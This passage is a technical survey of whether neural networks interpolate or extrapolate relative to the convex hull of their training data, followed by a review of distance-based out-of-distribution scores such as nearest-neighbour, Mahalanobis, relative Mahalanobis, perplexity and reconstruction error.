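Other distributions have different thresholds. Dyer, Furedi and McDiarmid found the threshold for a cube in *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube*. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) reviews such results and credits the threshold for the ball to Pivovarov. The table gives the leading term of each threshold.

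| Source of the points | Threshold | 30 dimensions | 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | e^(d/2) | 3.3 million | 5 × 10^21 |
| Uniform in a cube | 2.14^d | 8 billion | 10^33 |
| Uniform in a ball | d^(d/2) | 10^22 | 10^100 |

The ball needs so many because a typical point in it is only about 1/d of the radius from the surface. A cut at that depth slices off a cap with roughly (2/d)^(d/2) of the volume, and a training point has to land in the cap. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, work out the shape of the transition. For large d, the share of the ball inside the hull is about

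exp(−(d/2) × N^(−2/d)).

With a million training points, this is 73% in 10 dimensions, 8% in 20 and 0.3% in 30.

The ball is the extreme case, since Chakraborti and colleagues explain that slightly more than d^(d/2) points always suffice for interpolation when they are spread uniformly over a convex shape. They also prove that at least exponentially many points are necessary for symmetric, log-concave distributions on convex shapes, a wide family with a single peak in the middle and thin tails. The exponential requirement therefore doesn't depend on choosing an unusual distribution.

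The argument depends on new points being as spread out as the training points. If the training points are spread twice as widely in every direction, a typical Gaussian new point is only half as far out relative to them. The chance that a training point lies farther out in the new point's direction rises from about e^(−d/2) to about e^(−d/8), and the number of training points needed for interpolation in 100 dimensions falls from 5 × 10^21 to about 270,000. For one family of distributions, Bonnet and colleagues prove that 3d ln d points, or about 1,400 in 100 dimensions, are enough when the training points are spread far more than √d times as widely as the new ones. A model trained on a far wider range of inputs than users supply could therefore interpolate even in many dimensions. The 2021 paper mainly considers new inputs from the same source as the training data.

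Features that can only be 0 or 1 make interpolation even harder. Every combination of such features is a corner of a cube, and a corner is never a weighted average of other corners. A new combination is therefore outside the hull of the training data unless the data already contain it. This applies to text if each token is represented as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking its place in the vocabulary. A new document is then in the hull of training documents of the same length only if it duplicates one of them.

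### The theorem in the 2021 paper

Balestriero and colleagues give a much lower threshold for the ball. They state in their first theorem that, as d grows, the chance of interpolation goes to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it. In 30 dimensions, this threshold is about 1,100, compared with 10^22 in the table above.

The lower figure cannot be right. Take N training points in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, and for each point draw a smaller ball whose diameter is the line from the centre to that point. Each small ball has a radius of at most 1/2, so it fills at most 2^(−d) of the large ball's volume. Together, the small balls cover the convex hull of the training points. (If a point z were outside all the small balls, every training point would reach less far than z in the direction of z, so no weighted average of the training points could equal z.) The hull therefore fills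 at most N/2^d of the large ball. With 1,100 points in 30 dimensions, a new point has at most about one chance in a million of falling inside the hull.

The source cited for the theorem is Bárány and Füredi (1988), but their paper, *On the shape of the convex hull of random points*, covers a different event, in which every sampled point is a vertex (corner) of the hull. *On the 1-convexity of random points in the d-dimensional spherical layer* (2018) builds on their method and gives an explicit bound. For a full ball, n random points are all vertices with probability above 1 − α whenever n is less than √(α × 2^d). The square root comes from the small balls, which give each point a chance of at most n/2^d of falling in the hull of the others. The chance that any of the n points does so is therefore at most n²/2^d. In 30 dimensions, 7,000 random points are all vertices with more than 95% probability.

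If the training points and a new point are all vertices of their convex hull, then the new point is outside the hull of the training points. The theorem is therefore correct that new points require extrapolation below the threshold. Its claim about what happens above the threshold is wrong, because even if some point among thousands is not a vertex, it doesn't follow that a new point is almost certainly inside the hull. Correcting the error strengthens the paper's conclusion, because interpolation in a ball requires d^(d/2) points, which grows faster than any exponential.

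### Which dimensions count

A natural objection is that real data only appear to have many dimensions. A photograph of a face may contain a million pixels, but a few dozen variables, such as pose, lighting and expression, might account for most of the differences between photographs of faces. These photographs would then lie near a manifold, a possibly curved, low-dimensional surface within the space of all images. One might hope that only this lower dimension affects whether a new photograph requires extrapolation.

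Balestriero and colleagues tested this with simulated data, estimating the chance of interpolation from 500,000 trials. They used three kinds of data:

- Gaussian points that fill all d dimensions of the space.
- Points on a curve, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but bends through all d dimensions.
- Gaussian points in a flat four-dimensional subspace of a space with more dimensions.

For the flat subspace, adding dimensions to the surrounding space did not change the number of points needed. This follows from the definition of the hull. If every extra coordinate is a fixed weighted sum of the first four, then weights that reproduce the first four coordinates of a new point also reproduce the rest. For the curve, the number of points needed kept growing with d, even though a single variable determines each point. "Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" concludes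 that the relevant number is d*, the dimension of the smallest flat subspace containing all the data.

A circle is the simplest example of why data with a low intrinsic dimension can still require extrapolation. Each point on a circle is described by one number, its angle, but the smallest flat space that contains the circle is a plane. The convex hull of any number of training points on the circle is a polygon inside it, so a new point on the circle is in the hull only if it coincides with a training point. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* uses the same example. With 1,000 evenly spaced training points on a circle of radius 1, every new point is within about 0.003 of a training point, yet the model extrapolates on almost all of them.

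However, d* alone doesn't determine the required sample size. A path of 100 straight segments of equal length, each in a new direction, has a d* of 100. A new point on the path is in the hull whenever training points lie on both sides of it on the same segment. With 10,000 random training points, this is true of about 98% of new points. The exponential growth of sample size with d* is therefore a property of data that resemble a Gaussian cloud, and it needs to be checked on real data.

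### Images and their representations

Balestriero and colleagues ran this check on three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs of many kinds of object). They first worked with the pixels, varying the number of dimensions either by keeping only a patch from the centre of each image or by blurring the image and keeping fewer pixels. In both cases, the share of test images in the hull of the training images fell roughly exponentially as the number of dimensions rose, and it was negligible well before the dimensions reached the full size of the images. Their largest patches had 147 dimensions, which is 19% of an MNIST image, 5% of a CIFAR image and less than 1% of an ImageNet image.

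The decline was slower for some datasets than others. To explain this, the paper measures how many linear directions account for between 90% and 99% of the variation in patches of a given size. ImageNet patches needed the fewest and MNIST patches the most. This fits the paper's account of d*, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values and so add few new directions.

A classifier usually makes its final decision from a representation, not from pixels, so interpolation might still happen in the representation. They therefore passed the images through ResNet-18, a fairly small image network whose representations have 512 coordinates. They picked 10, 20 or 30 coordinates at random and counted the test images that fell in the hull of the training images. The table below gives their results for a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, alongside approximate values from the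 exact Gaussian formula for training sets of the same size. MNIST and CIFAR had 50,000 training images each, and ImageNet had a million.

| Coordinates | Gaussian, 50,000 points | MNIST | CIFAR | Gaussian, 1 million points | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 95% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 52% | 21% | 45% | 26% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 14% | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The rule of thumb e^(d/2) would have been misleading here. It gives 22,000 as a sufficient number of training images in 20 dimensions. ImageNet has 45 times as many, yet only 26% of its test images were in the hull. The exact formula comes much closer, but its error is in the opposite direction from what one would expect if natural images were easier to enclose than Gaussian points. Balestriero and colleagues remark that the representations behave more like Gaussian samples than the pixels do.

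MNIST is the exception, with 52% of its images in the hull at 20 coordinates, though that figure varied by 17 percentage points depending on which coordinates were chosen. A network trained on photographs may also use only a few of its directions to represent black-and-white digits, which would make d* small.

They also replaced the network with a random linear projection of the pixels. For MNIST, 83%, 12% and 0% of images fell inside the hull, almost exactly the Gaussian values. For ImageNet, the figures were 81%, 48% and 22%, slightly below the Gaussian value at 10 dimensions and far above it at 30. Differences in contrast could produce this pattern, since low-contrast images land near the centre of the cloud, where the hull easily encloses them, and high-contrast ones land far out.

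Using all 512 coordinates instead of 30 cannot make interpolation more common. If a weighted average of training representations matches a new image in all 512 coordinates, it also matches in any 30 of them, so an image outside the hull in 30 coordinates is also outside it in all 512. For ImageNet and the pretrained network, at most about 1% of test images can therefore be in the hull of the full representations.

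Two-dimensional maps of a dataset can make points outside the hull look as if they are inside it. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight popular mapping methods, including t-SNE and isomap, to all the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Every corner is outside the hull of the others, but many appeared to be surrounded in the maps. These methods are designed to keep neighbours together, and they discard the information about the hull.

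A projection that preserves all the distances between points doesn't rescue interpolation either. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that N points can keep their distances to within a factor of 1 ± ε in a space of

24 log(N) / (3ε² − 2ε³)

dimensions. If N is as large as 2^d, as interpolation in d dimensions might require, this is more than 16d even for the loosest useful ε. The lemma then guarantees no reduction at all.

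### What good performance outside the hull shows

The last steps of the argument concern performance. Suppose that a classifier labels 90% of test images correctly and that 1% of the images are in the hull. Its accuracy outside the hull must then be between 89.9%, if it gets every image inside right, and 90.9%, if it gets every one wrong. When nearly all inputs are outside the hull, accuracy there is nearly the same as overall accuracy, so being outside doesn't mean the model will probably fail, unless it fails on most inputs. A detector that flagged every image outside the ImageNet hull as out-of-distribution (OOD) would have a false positive rate of about 99%.

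This is a strong argument against using the hull as a boundary in high dimensions. It leaves open whether the few inputs inside the hull are easier, because Balestriero and colleagues do not compare accuracy inside and outside. Barbiero and colleagues made that comparison for 109 classification datasets, mostly from before the hull argument became well known. The datasets had 47 to 44,819 examples and 2 to 3,758 features. The researchers trained three standard kinds of classifier and calculated an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

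| Classifier | F1 inside the hull | F1 outside the hull |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Support vector machine | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.88 | 0.82 |

All three did somewhat worse outside the hull, but still performed well there. The boundary itself may not cause the difference, since points outside the hull are at the edge of the data and tend to have fewer training points near them. The two columns may also weight the datasets differently, because some datasets have hardly any test points inside. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the hull has a key role in assessing generalisation, but add that when a dataset has more features than examples, a new point almost never falls in the hull, which makes the calculation useless. Their findings are compatible with the 2021 argument, because the hull can provide some information when a fair share of inputs fall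 on each side of it, but almost no information when nearly all of them fall outside.

The test images in the 2021 argument came from the same collections as the training images, so they were in-distribution even though they were outside the hull. The statistical guarantees described earlier cover such inputs whether or not they are in the hull. Success on these images shows that models can extrapolate in the hull sense, but it isn't evidence that they behave well on inputs from a different source, such as a kind of request that the alignment training never included.

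This mistake is easy to make because people also use "extrapolation" for generalising to new kinds of situation. Balestriero and colleagues conclude only that the existing definition is a poor guide to performance, and they call for geometric definitions that match performance better. Critics have replied that the convex hull was the wrong boundary to use.

### Language models

The experiments date from 2021 and concern images. Nobody appears to have published the same test on a language model's representations. *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (2025) applies the conclusion to the models behind chatbots, but it cites the 2021 paper without measuring anything itself.

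The Gaussian formula gives a rough idea of what such a test might find. K2-Horizon's largest model saw 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining. If each token supplied one Gaussian training point, those points would enclose half of all new points in about 50 dimensions, and hardly any in a few hundred. The roughly 90,000 safety examples in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set would enclose half of new points in only about 15 dimensions. These figures are only a rough guide, because real representations are not Gaussian and may vary mostly along far fewer directions than they have coordinates. But interpolation would be common only if the data spanned at most a few dozen linear dimensions.

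Some researchers still treat the hull as a limit on what language models can do. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) predicts that a language model will "fail catastrophically" when generating scientific data for combinations of parameters outside the hull of its training examples. It advises users not to trust numerical data for any configuration that is not a weighted average of training examples, and says that fine-tuning only enlarges the hull. In its main example, a short-circuit experiment on an electrical device, the generated data were badly wrong in the nonlinear part of the process. The paper attributes this failure to the experiment lying outside the hull in the model's high-dimensional space of token embeddings.

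If the 2021 argument carries over to text, this explanation cannot be right as it stands, because the prompts that the same model answers well would also be outside the hull. A failure outside the hull is evidence that the boundary matters only if the model succeeds less often outside it than inside. The advice is more reasonable if the hull covers only a few physical quantities, such as voltage and temperature, because a decent set of experiments would then enclose many new ones. The distance-based measure of Cen and colleagues avoids the problem because it distinguishes inputs slightly outside the training data from those far outside.

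## Whether the convex hull is the right boundary

A detector that flagged every input outside the convex hull of the training data would flag nearly all ordinary test images, as Balestriero and colleagues' ImageNet experiment showed. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, therefore warn against treating every input outside the hull as out-of-distribution (OOD). Critics of the 2021 argument have asked whether the hull would be more useful in a different space and whether another boundary would work better.

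### Points between their neighbours but outside the hull

*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) gives the main reply. It starts from two neurons that respond to a single quantity x, each along a bell curve. Suppose the first neuron's response peaks at x = 0 and the second's at x = 1, and each response is exp(−D²/2), where D is the distance from the peak. The training inputs are x = 0 and x = 1, and the new input is x = 0.5.

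The new value of x is halfway between the two training values, so it is inside their hull. But later layers of the network receive only the two responses, which are (1, 0.61) and (0.61, 1) for the training inputs and (0.88, 0.88) for the new one. The hull of the training responses is the line segment between them, which passes through (0.80, 0.80), so the new point is outside it. As x varies, the responses trace a curve, and the new point lies between the two training points on that curve.

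Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated this objection with a simulated curve, answering that the hull depends on the flat space around the curve. The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about which coordinates matter for a network's performance.

### Looking for the hull in a smaller space

Bonnasse-Gahot looked for suitable coordinates with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. The method was as follows:

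1. Train an image classifier whose last hidden layer has 128 coordinates, then freeze it.
2. Train an autoencoder to compress the training images' 128 activations to k numbers and reconstruct them, with k set to 2, 4, 8 or 16.
3. Give the reconstructed activations of test images to the classifier's final layer and measure its accuracy. The smallest k that preserves the original accuracy is the estimated intrinsic dimension.
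4. In the space of k numbers (the latent space), count how many test images fall in the hull of the training images.

On artificial data with a known intrinsic dimension, the method recovered the right value. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each, 4 or 8 numbers were enough to preserve accuracy, and more accurate networks needed fewer. Almost all test images fell inside the hull with up to 8 numbers, and about half did with 16. Bonnasse-Gahot concludes that these networks interpolate after all.

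The high share of images in the hull is unsurprising in a space with so few dimensions, since a training set of this size encloses most new points in 10 dimensions even if the data are Gaussian. The reply therefore depends on whether the 4 to 8 numbers keep everything that matters about an image.

Nine numbers are always enough to preserve every decision of a ten-class classifier. The final layer computes ten scores, each a weighted sum of the activations, and the highest score wins. Only the differences between scores affect the result, and nine differences determine all the others. Needing only 4 to 8 numbers is therefore not a dramatic reduction. By the same reasoning, a classifier for the thousand classes of ImageNet could need up to 999 numbers. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so it might use every coordinate of its representation. Bonnasse-Gahot's networks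 were also small, with a few layers each, so the result may not carry over to large models.

The autoencoder may also pull new points inwards. It learns only from training activations, so it tends to discard any direction in which they don't vary. Suppose all the training points lie on the horizontal axis between 0 and 1. An autoencoder with k = 1 would keep the horizontal coordinate and drop the vertical one. It would place the new point (0.5, 100) at 0.5, well inside the hull. The hull check would miss the problem, but comparing the point with its reconstruction, (0.5, 0), would reveal it.

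The accuracy check shows that the autoencoder kept what the classifier needed for ordinary test images, but those images came from the same collections as the training images. The experiment doesn't show whether an unfamiliar image, such as an X-ray, would also land inside the latent hull. We would need to know that before using the hull to detect OOD inputs.

### Distance predicts errors better than the hull

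At k = 16, about half of the test images were inside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare hull membership with distance to the nearest training point as predictors of a correct answer. In a logistic regression using both, distance contributed more. Images inside the hull tended to be closer to the training data, but correctly classified images were closer than misclassified ones both inside and outside the hull. Being inside the hull improved the odds of a correct answer in some experiments, but not reliably. The simplest networks on CIFAR-10 didn't fit the pattern for some measures of distance, though Bonnasse-Gahot notes that these networks performed poorly anyway.

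Hulls can contain large gaps, which helps to explain the result. In *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, Yousefzadeh (2023) imagines a medical model trained on patients aged 5 to 10 and 80 to 90. A patient aged 40 is inside the hull but 30 years from the nearest training patient, while a patient aged 91 is outside it by only a year. Barbiero and colleagues also observe that a model may do better just outside the hull than in a sparse region inside it, although they expect points outside to be harder in most practical cases.

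Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, tested the effect of a gap in the training data. They trained a tiny language model to add and multiply whole numbers from 0 to 127, written in binary, and held out a quarter of the 16,384 possible pairs in three ways.

| Held-out pairs | Correct sums | Correct products |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 100% | 98.9% |
| Similar strings of digits | 100% | 97.5% |
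| Both numbers from 32 to 95 | 93.7% | 94.3% |

All the held-out pairs are outside the hull of the training pairs when treated as strings of zeros and ones, because each is a new corner of a cube. The model was still perfect on many of them. The pairs in the last row are inside the hull when treated as pairs of values, because the training data surround them, yet the model did worst on them. Maltoni and Ferrara infer that the model converts digits into values internally, so a gap in the values lowers its accuracy more than a gap in the strings. The drop is modest, however, and the model still answered most questions in the gap correctly.

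### Four meanings of going beyond the data

Part of the dispute is about words, and an example from *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) helps to separate their meanings. The positions of mobile phones are points in three-dimensional space, but they lie close to the Earth's surface, which is curved and two-dimensional. Suppose the Earth is a smooth sphere and a model learns to predict temperature from the positions of phones on land. The table compares four new positions.

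| New position | In the hull? | Between training phones along the surface? | Distance to nearest training phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| City street | No | Yes | A few metres |
| Ship in mid-Atlantic | No | Yes | Over 1,000 km |
| Mine 1 km below a town | Yes | No | 1 km |
| Aeroplane 10 km above a city | No | No | 10 km |

Interpolation within the convex hull covers only the mine, because straight lines between phones pass underground. It is a poor guide to the temperature there, since rock at that depth is typically about 25 degrees warmer than the surface.

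**Interpolation along the manifold** covers the street and the ship, which lie on the surface between training phones. François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software library, proposed this as the relevant meaning of interpolation for neural networks. "Between" can still be ambiguous on a curved surface. Ord points out that a closed loop divides a sphere into two finite parts, and it isn't obvious which is inside.

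**Local generalisation** is Chollet's term for performance that declines gradually with distance from the training points, even across the edge of the hull. The model should do well on the street and less well on the ship. But straight-line distance would make the aeroplane look much safer than the ship, although the air outside the aeroplane is around −50 °C. A useful distance would have to weight a vertical kilometre far more heavily than a horizontal one.

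**Hyperpolation** is Ord's term for generalising into a dimension in which the data never varied. Predictions for the mine and the aeroplane require it, because the training phones were all at the same altitude. For data in a flat space, Ord defines it using the affine hull, which is the set of weighted sums of the training points whose weights add up to 1 but may be negative. The convex hull of two points is the line segment between them, and their affine hull is the whole line through them. Prediction on the rest of the line is extrapolation, and prediction off the line is hyperpolation.

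Hyperpolation can succeed if the true rule is simple. Ord considers measurements along a line that fit

f(x) = cos(√(x² + 400)).

Replacing 400 with y² gives cos(√(x² + y²)), a pattern of circular ripples. The measurements are then a slice through the ripples, 20 units from their centre. But a surface that repeats the same curve for every y fits the measurements equally well. At x = 0 and y = 0, the ripples have a height of 1 and the repeated curve has a height of 0.41. The learner cannot choose between the two surfaces from the data alone, so it has to rely on a preference for simple rules.

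Ord also discusses models that turn a photograph into a video. A single photograph contains no variation in time, so predicting the next frames is hyperpolation from that photograph, but not from the training data, which contain many videos. Similarly, responding to a failed call to an outside program may require hyperpolation from safety data in which every call succeeds, but not from the pretraining data.

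The strict definition of hyperpolation would rarely apply to a real network, because representations usually vary at least slightly in almost every direction. A practical definition would have to include directions in which the training data hardly vary. Ord leaves open how much a few examples off the surface would help. In 2024, Ord suggested that generative models were bad at hyperpolation, partly because they had apparently produced no new results in mathematics or science, but that evidence is now out of date.

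*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) concludes that both sides of the hull debate are probably right. Most predictions extrapolate from the hull but nearly interpolate along the manifold, and networks probably do badly beyond the manifold. The paper describes an experiment by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who trained a network to return even numbers unchanged. The network also worked on nearby even numbers, but it gave nonsense answers for odd numbers. The value 7 is between 6 and 8, but every even number ends in 0 in binary, so an odd number changes a digit that never varied in training, which makes this a case of hyperpolation.

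*Deep Manifold Part 2* (2025) goes further and claims that interpolation and extrapolation are the same operation, "manifold traversal". Even if this is true, it wouldn't help a developer decide which predictions to trust.

### Enlarging the hull or measuring the distance to it

The hull is still a practical boundary when there are few variables. *Data-driven Approach for Interpolation of Sparse Data* (2025) describes a method for estimating values between particle-physics measurements. The method performs poorly beyond the range of the measurements, so the researchers use it only inside the measurements' convex hull.

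Engineers need a boundary most when a computer searches for the input with the best predicted result, since the search may find an input that looks good only because the prediction is wrong. In *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, Zhu and Burer (2025) review ways to keep such a search near the data. The hull may be too strict, given the 2021 argument, so one option, which they credit to Maragno and colleagues, is to enlarge it to include every point within a distance ε of the hull.

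Zhu and Burer's method applies the hull to inputs and results together. It rejects an input if no weighted average of the observed examples matches both the input and its predicted result. In one illustration, the true function is (x − 1.75)², which is lowest at 1.75, but the model is a straight line fitted to four examples with x between 1 and 3. A search for the minimum within the hull of the inputs alone picks x = 1, where the line is lowest. Their method picks about 1.37, and the prediction error falls from 0.47 to 0.14.

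They compared the methods in 37,800 experiments on seven test functions. The new hull gave a smaller prediction error than the ordinary one in over 60% of the experiments. Enlarging the new hull by 5% or 10% of the diameter of the search region usually increased the error.

These functions had only 2 to 10 inputs. With many more dimensions, the margin may have to be so large that the hull hardly matters. With a million Gaussian training points in 512 dimensions, for example, a typical new point is √512, or about 22.6, from the centre. The farthest training point in that direction reaches only about 4.9. The hull therefore ends about 17.7 short of the new point, and the margin ε must be at least that large to include it.

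Real data may be more favourable. Yousefzadeh reports that the distance from a test point to the hull is usually within 30% of the hull's diameter, and for some models within 5% in the representation space. The paper also proposes a score that rises with an input's distance to the hull, the size of the gap around it, and its closeness to a boundary between classes, but the results section is empty.

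A single distance also doesn't show what is unusual about an input. Yousefzadeh and Cao recommend that models report how far they extrapolate and in which directions, and that human experts review extreme cases. In their example, a medical model's training patients are aged 25 to 60, but the Hispanic patients among them are all aged 30 to 40. A Hispanic patient aged 50 is outside the hull, even though neither the age nor the ethnicity is unusual alone. If the report named age and ethnicity, the doctor would know what to check. Such a report would be harder to produce for a language model, because the coordinates of its representation have no such obvious meanings.

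*Everything all at once* (2025), a paper on exposure to pesticide mixtures, describes a measure for planned changes. It divides the distance from the hull to the new point by the distance from the old point to the new one. If a change moves a point by 10 units and ends 4 units outside the hull, the result is 40%. The paper adds that regions inside the hull may also have little or no support in the data, so a result of 0% doesn't mean the change is safe.

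Categorical variables cause a further problem. Yousefzadeh and Cao note that the hull of a nurse, a farmer and a programmer includes a point that is 20% nurse, 50% farmer and 30% programmer. If each person in the data has only one job, this point corresponds to nobody. Yousefzadeh and Cao therefore suggest restricting the hull to points that could occur in reality.

### Two inferences about trust

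A pessimist could argue that if every deployed input requires extrapolation, and nobody can trust a model when it extrapolates, then nobody can ever trust safety training.

*On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) states the second premise strongly, claiming that a network "knows nothing outside the support of the data". It bases this on the universal approximation theorem. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, some network approximates it as closely as desired throughout that region. The theorem doesn't cover inputs outside the region, but this doesn't imply that networks fail on them.

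The pessimistic argument has two premises, that new inputs require extrapolation and that models are unreliable when they extrapolate, but "extrapolation" has a different sense in each. If it means prediction outside the hull, the first premise is probably close to true, but the second is false, because image classifiers correctly label most test images that lie outside the hull. If it means prediction outside the support, the second premise is more plausible, but the first is false, because a new request from the same source as the training requests normally lies within their support, even if it is outside their hull. A clean result on 10,000 representative prompts therefore still puts an upper bound on the failure rate for similar prompts, however many are outside the hull.

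The optimistic argument is that an input's novelty doesn't matter, because every deployed input requires extrapolation and models perform well anyway. *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* warns that the word "always" in the 2021 paper's title can make extrapolation seem "somehow banal".

This argument depends on the false premise that all inputs outside the hull are equally new. The test images in the 2021 experiments were outside the hull but still in-distribution, and even among such images, Bonnasse-Gahot found more errors on those farther from the training data.

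Good average performance outside the hull can also hide failures on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose all of an assistant's inputs are outside the hull, and 5% of them are unlike anything in its safety training. If it mishandles 40% of these and 1% of the rest, its overall failure rate is only about 3%, but two-thirds of its failures come from the unfamiliar 5%.

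## Measuring an input's distance from the training data

In high dimensions, almost every new input falls outside the convex hull of the training data. Distance is a matter of degree, so a developer can decide how far is too far. Most distance scores use a network's representation of the input, but they differ in what they compare it with.

### Distance to the nearest training examples

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, compare a new input with individual training examples:

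1. Run every training example through the network, scale its representation to length 1 and store it.
2. Do the same with the new input to get z*.
3. Sort the stored representations by their distance from z*. The score is the distance to the k-th nearest, r_k(z*) = ‖z* − z_(k)‖.

The distance between two representations scaled to unit length is √(2 − 2 cos θ), so it depends only on the angle θ between them. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for a collection of 50,000 images. With k = 1, a single odd training example would make every input near it look familiar.

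Using the distance to the kth nearest training example as a score assumes that unfamiliar inputs are far from the training data in representation space, but it assumes nothing about the shape of the training distribution. The distance also gives a rough estimate of density. If the 50th nearest of 50,000 training examples is at distance r, a ball of radius r around the new input contains 0.1% of the training data. The score therefore depends on the choice of representation, as all density thresholds do.

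### Distance in units of the data's spread

Nearest-neighbour distance gives every direction the same weight, even if the training data vary widely in one direction and hardly at all in another. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. Let μ be the mean of the training representations and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction. The squared distance of z is

MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

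Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, rewrite this as a sum over perpendicular directions,

MD(z) = l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + …,

where l is how far z lies from the mean along a direction, and λ is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the training data along it.

Suppose the training data have mean (0, 0) and standard deviations of 3 horizontally and 0.2 vertically, with no correlation between the two directions. The point (6, 0) then has a Mahalanobis distance of 6/3 = 2 from the mean, and (0, 1) has a distance of 1/0.2 = 5, although their ordinary distances are 6 and 1. If the data are Gaussian, about 14% of points from the training distribution have a Mahalanobis distance above 2, but only about four in a million have one above 5.

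Data with these spreads form a long, thin band along the horizontal axis. A step off the band adds fifteen times as much distance as an equal step along it, so the score roughly measures distance from the flat surface near which the data lie. The score rises fastest in directions where the training data hardly vary, which makes it a practical version of Ord's idea of hyperpolation.

Mahalanobis distance can fail badly when the training data lie on a curved surface. If the training points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, the variance is 1/2 in every direction and each training point scores √2. The centre of the circle scores 0, so it is rated the most familiar input, although it is a distance of 1 from every training point.

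The formula suits Gaussian data, for which the negative logarithm of the density is a constant plus half of MD(z), as Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. Ranking such inputs by distance is therefore the same as ranking them by rarity. For classifiers, researchers usually compute a separate mean for each class and one covariance matrix for all of them, and take the distance to the nearest class mean. *ReMaD* (2026), which applies this method to large pretrained models, points out that the method allows for elongated clusters, whereas Euclidean distance assumes round ones.

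### Subtracting a background model

Mahalanobis distance adds up contributions from every direction, including those irrelevant to novelty. Suppose an input is 5 standard deviations from the mean in one direction and ordinary in 1,000 others. The ordinary directions contribute about 1,000 to the squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 45 across inputs, so the extra 25 from the unusual direction is hard to detect. The AUROC for detecting such inputs would be about 0.65, compared with over 0.99 using the unusual direction alone.

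Ren, Fort and colleagues found this pattern in a classifier trained on photographs of 100 kinds of object. Photographs of other kinds of object scored higher in the 120 directions with the most variance, but about the same as familiar photographs in the rest. Their remedy, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a background model:

RMD(z) = MD_k(z) − MD₀(z).

Here MD_k uses the mean of class k and the shared covariance matrix, while MD₀ uses the mean and covariance of all the training data. The score is the smallest RMD over the classes. Directions that don't distinguish the classes contribute almost equally to MD_k and MD₀, so their contributions cancel. The AUROC on the photographs rose from 0.75 to 0.81.

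The gain was larger for BERT, a pretrained language model, on a test with user requests that a system does not support, where the AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.92. After the researchers fine-tuned BERT on the supported requests, however, both versions scored about 0.98. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning removes many of the irrelevant features.

Subtracting a background score also helps with the earlier example of two bell curves, in which −2 and 2 both have a squared distance of 4 from the training mean of 0. If the background model is the other source, centred on 2, the relative scores are 4 − 16 = −12 for −2 and 4 − 0 = 4 for 2. Now only 2, which probably came from the other source, looks suspicious. This works because the background model matches the other source. Developers can't count on such a match when the new inputs are of a kind they didn't foresee.

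### Perplexity

A language model's own probabilities also provide a score. The perplexity of a text y₁, …, y_T after a prompt x is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_(t−1))).

If the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if it had chosen each token from four equally likely ones.

Perplexity can reveal an unfamiliar input only if the model gives it a low probability. Stock phrases and repetitive text are easy to predict whatever their source, and image models can also give out-of-distribution images a high likelihood. Ren, Luo and colleagues describe a summarising model, trained on BBC articles, that often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". A model that has learned such a sentence may give it a high probability, so the summary's perplexity would be low even though the summary is useless.

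### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder with a compressing part E and a reconstructing part D gives the score

‖z − D(E(z))‖².

This method relies on the autoencoder reconstructing familiar representations well and unfamiliar ones badly. An autoencoder that keeps only the horizontal coordinate, like the one described earlier, has a large error on points far from the horizontal axis. But its error on (600, 0) is 0, even though that point's Mahalanobis distance is 200 with horizontal and vertical standard deviations of 3 and 0.2. Reconstruction error measures an input's distance from the surface of points the autoencoder can reproduce, so it can miss an input that lies on that surface but far from the training data.

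A sparse autoencoder has many more directions to draw on but uses only a few for each input:

D(E(z)) = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …,

where b is a fixed vector, the v's are learned directions and most of the f's are zero. The error is large when an input needs a direction that the autoencoder never learned. It may be small when an input combines known directions in a new way. For example, an autoencoder with one direction for medical advice and another for pirate slang might reconstruct medical advice in pirate slang quite well, even if no training text combined them. A developer could look for unusual combinations of active directions as well, but this would require a further score.

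### Setting the threshold

These scores mean little without a comparison. In 512 dimensions, a typical point from a Gaussian is about 22.6 standard deviations from the mean, so a Mahalanobis distance of 20 is not unusually large. Developers therefore score a set of familiar inputs and choose a threshold that few of them exceed. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sorts the nearest-neighbour distances of n reference inputs from smallest to largest and uses the distance at position n × (1 − α) as the threshold, where α is the acceptable false positive rate. With 1,000 inputs and α = 1%, the threshold is the 990th smallest distance.

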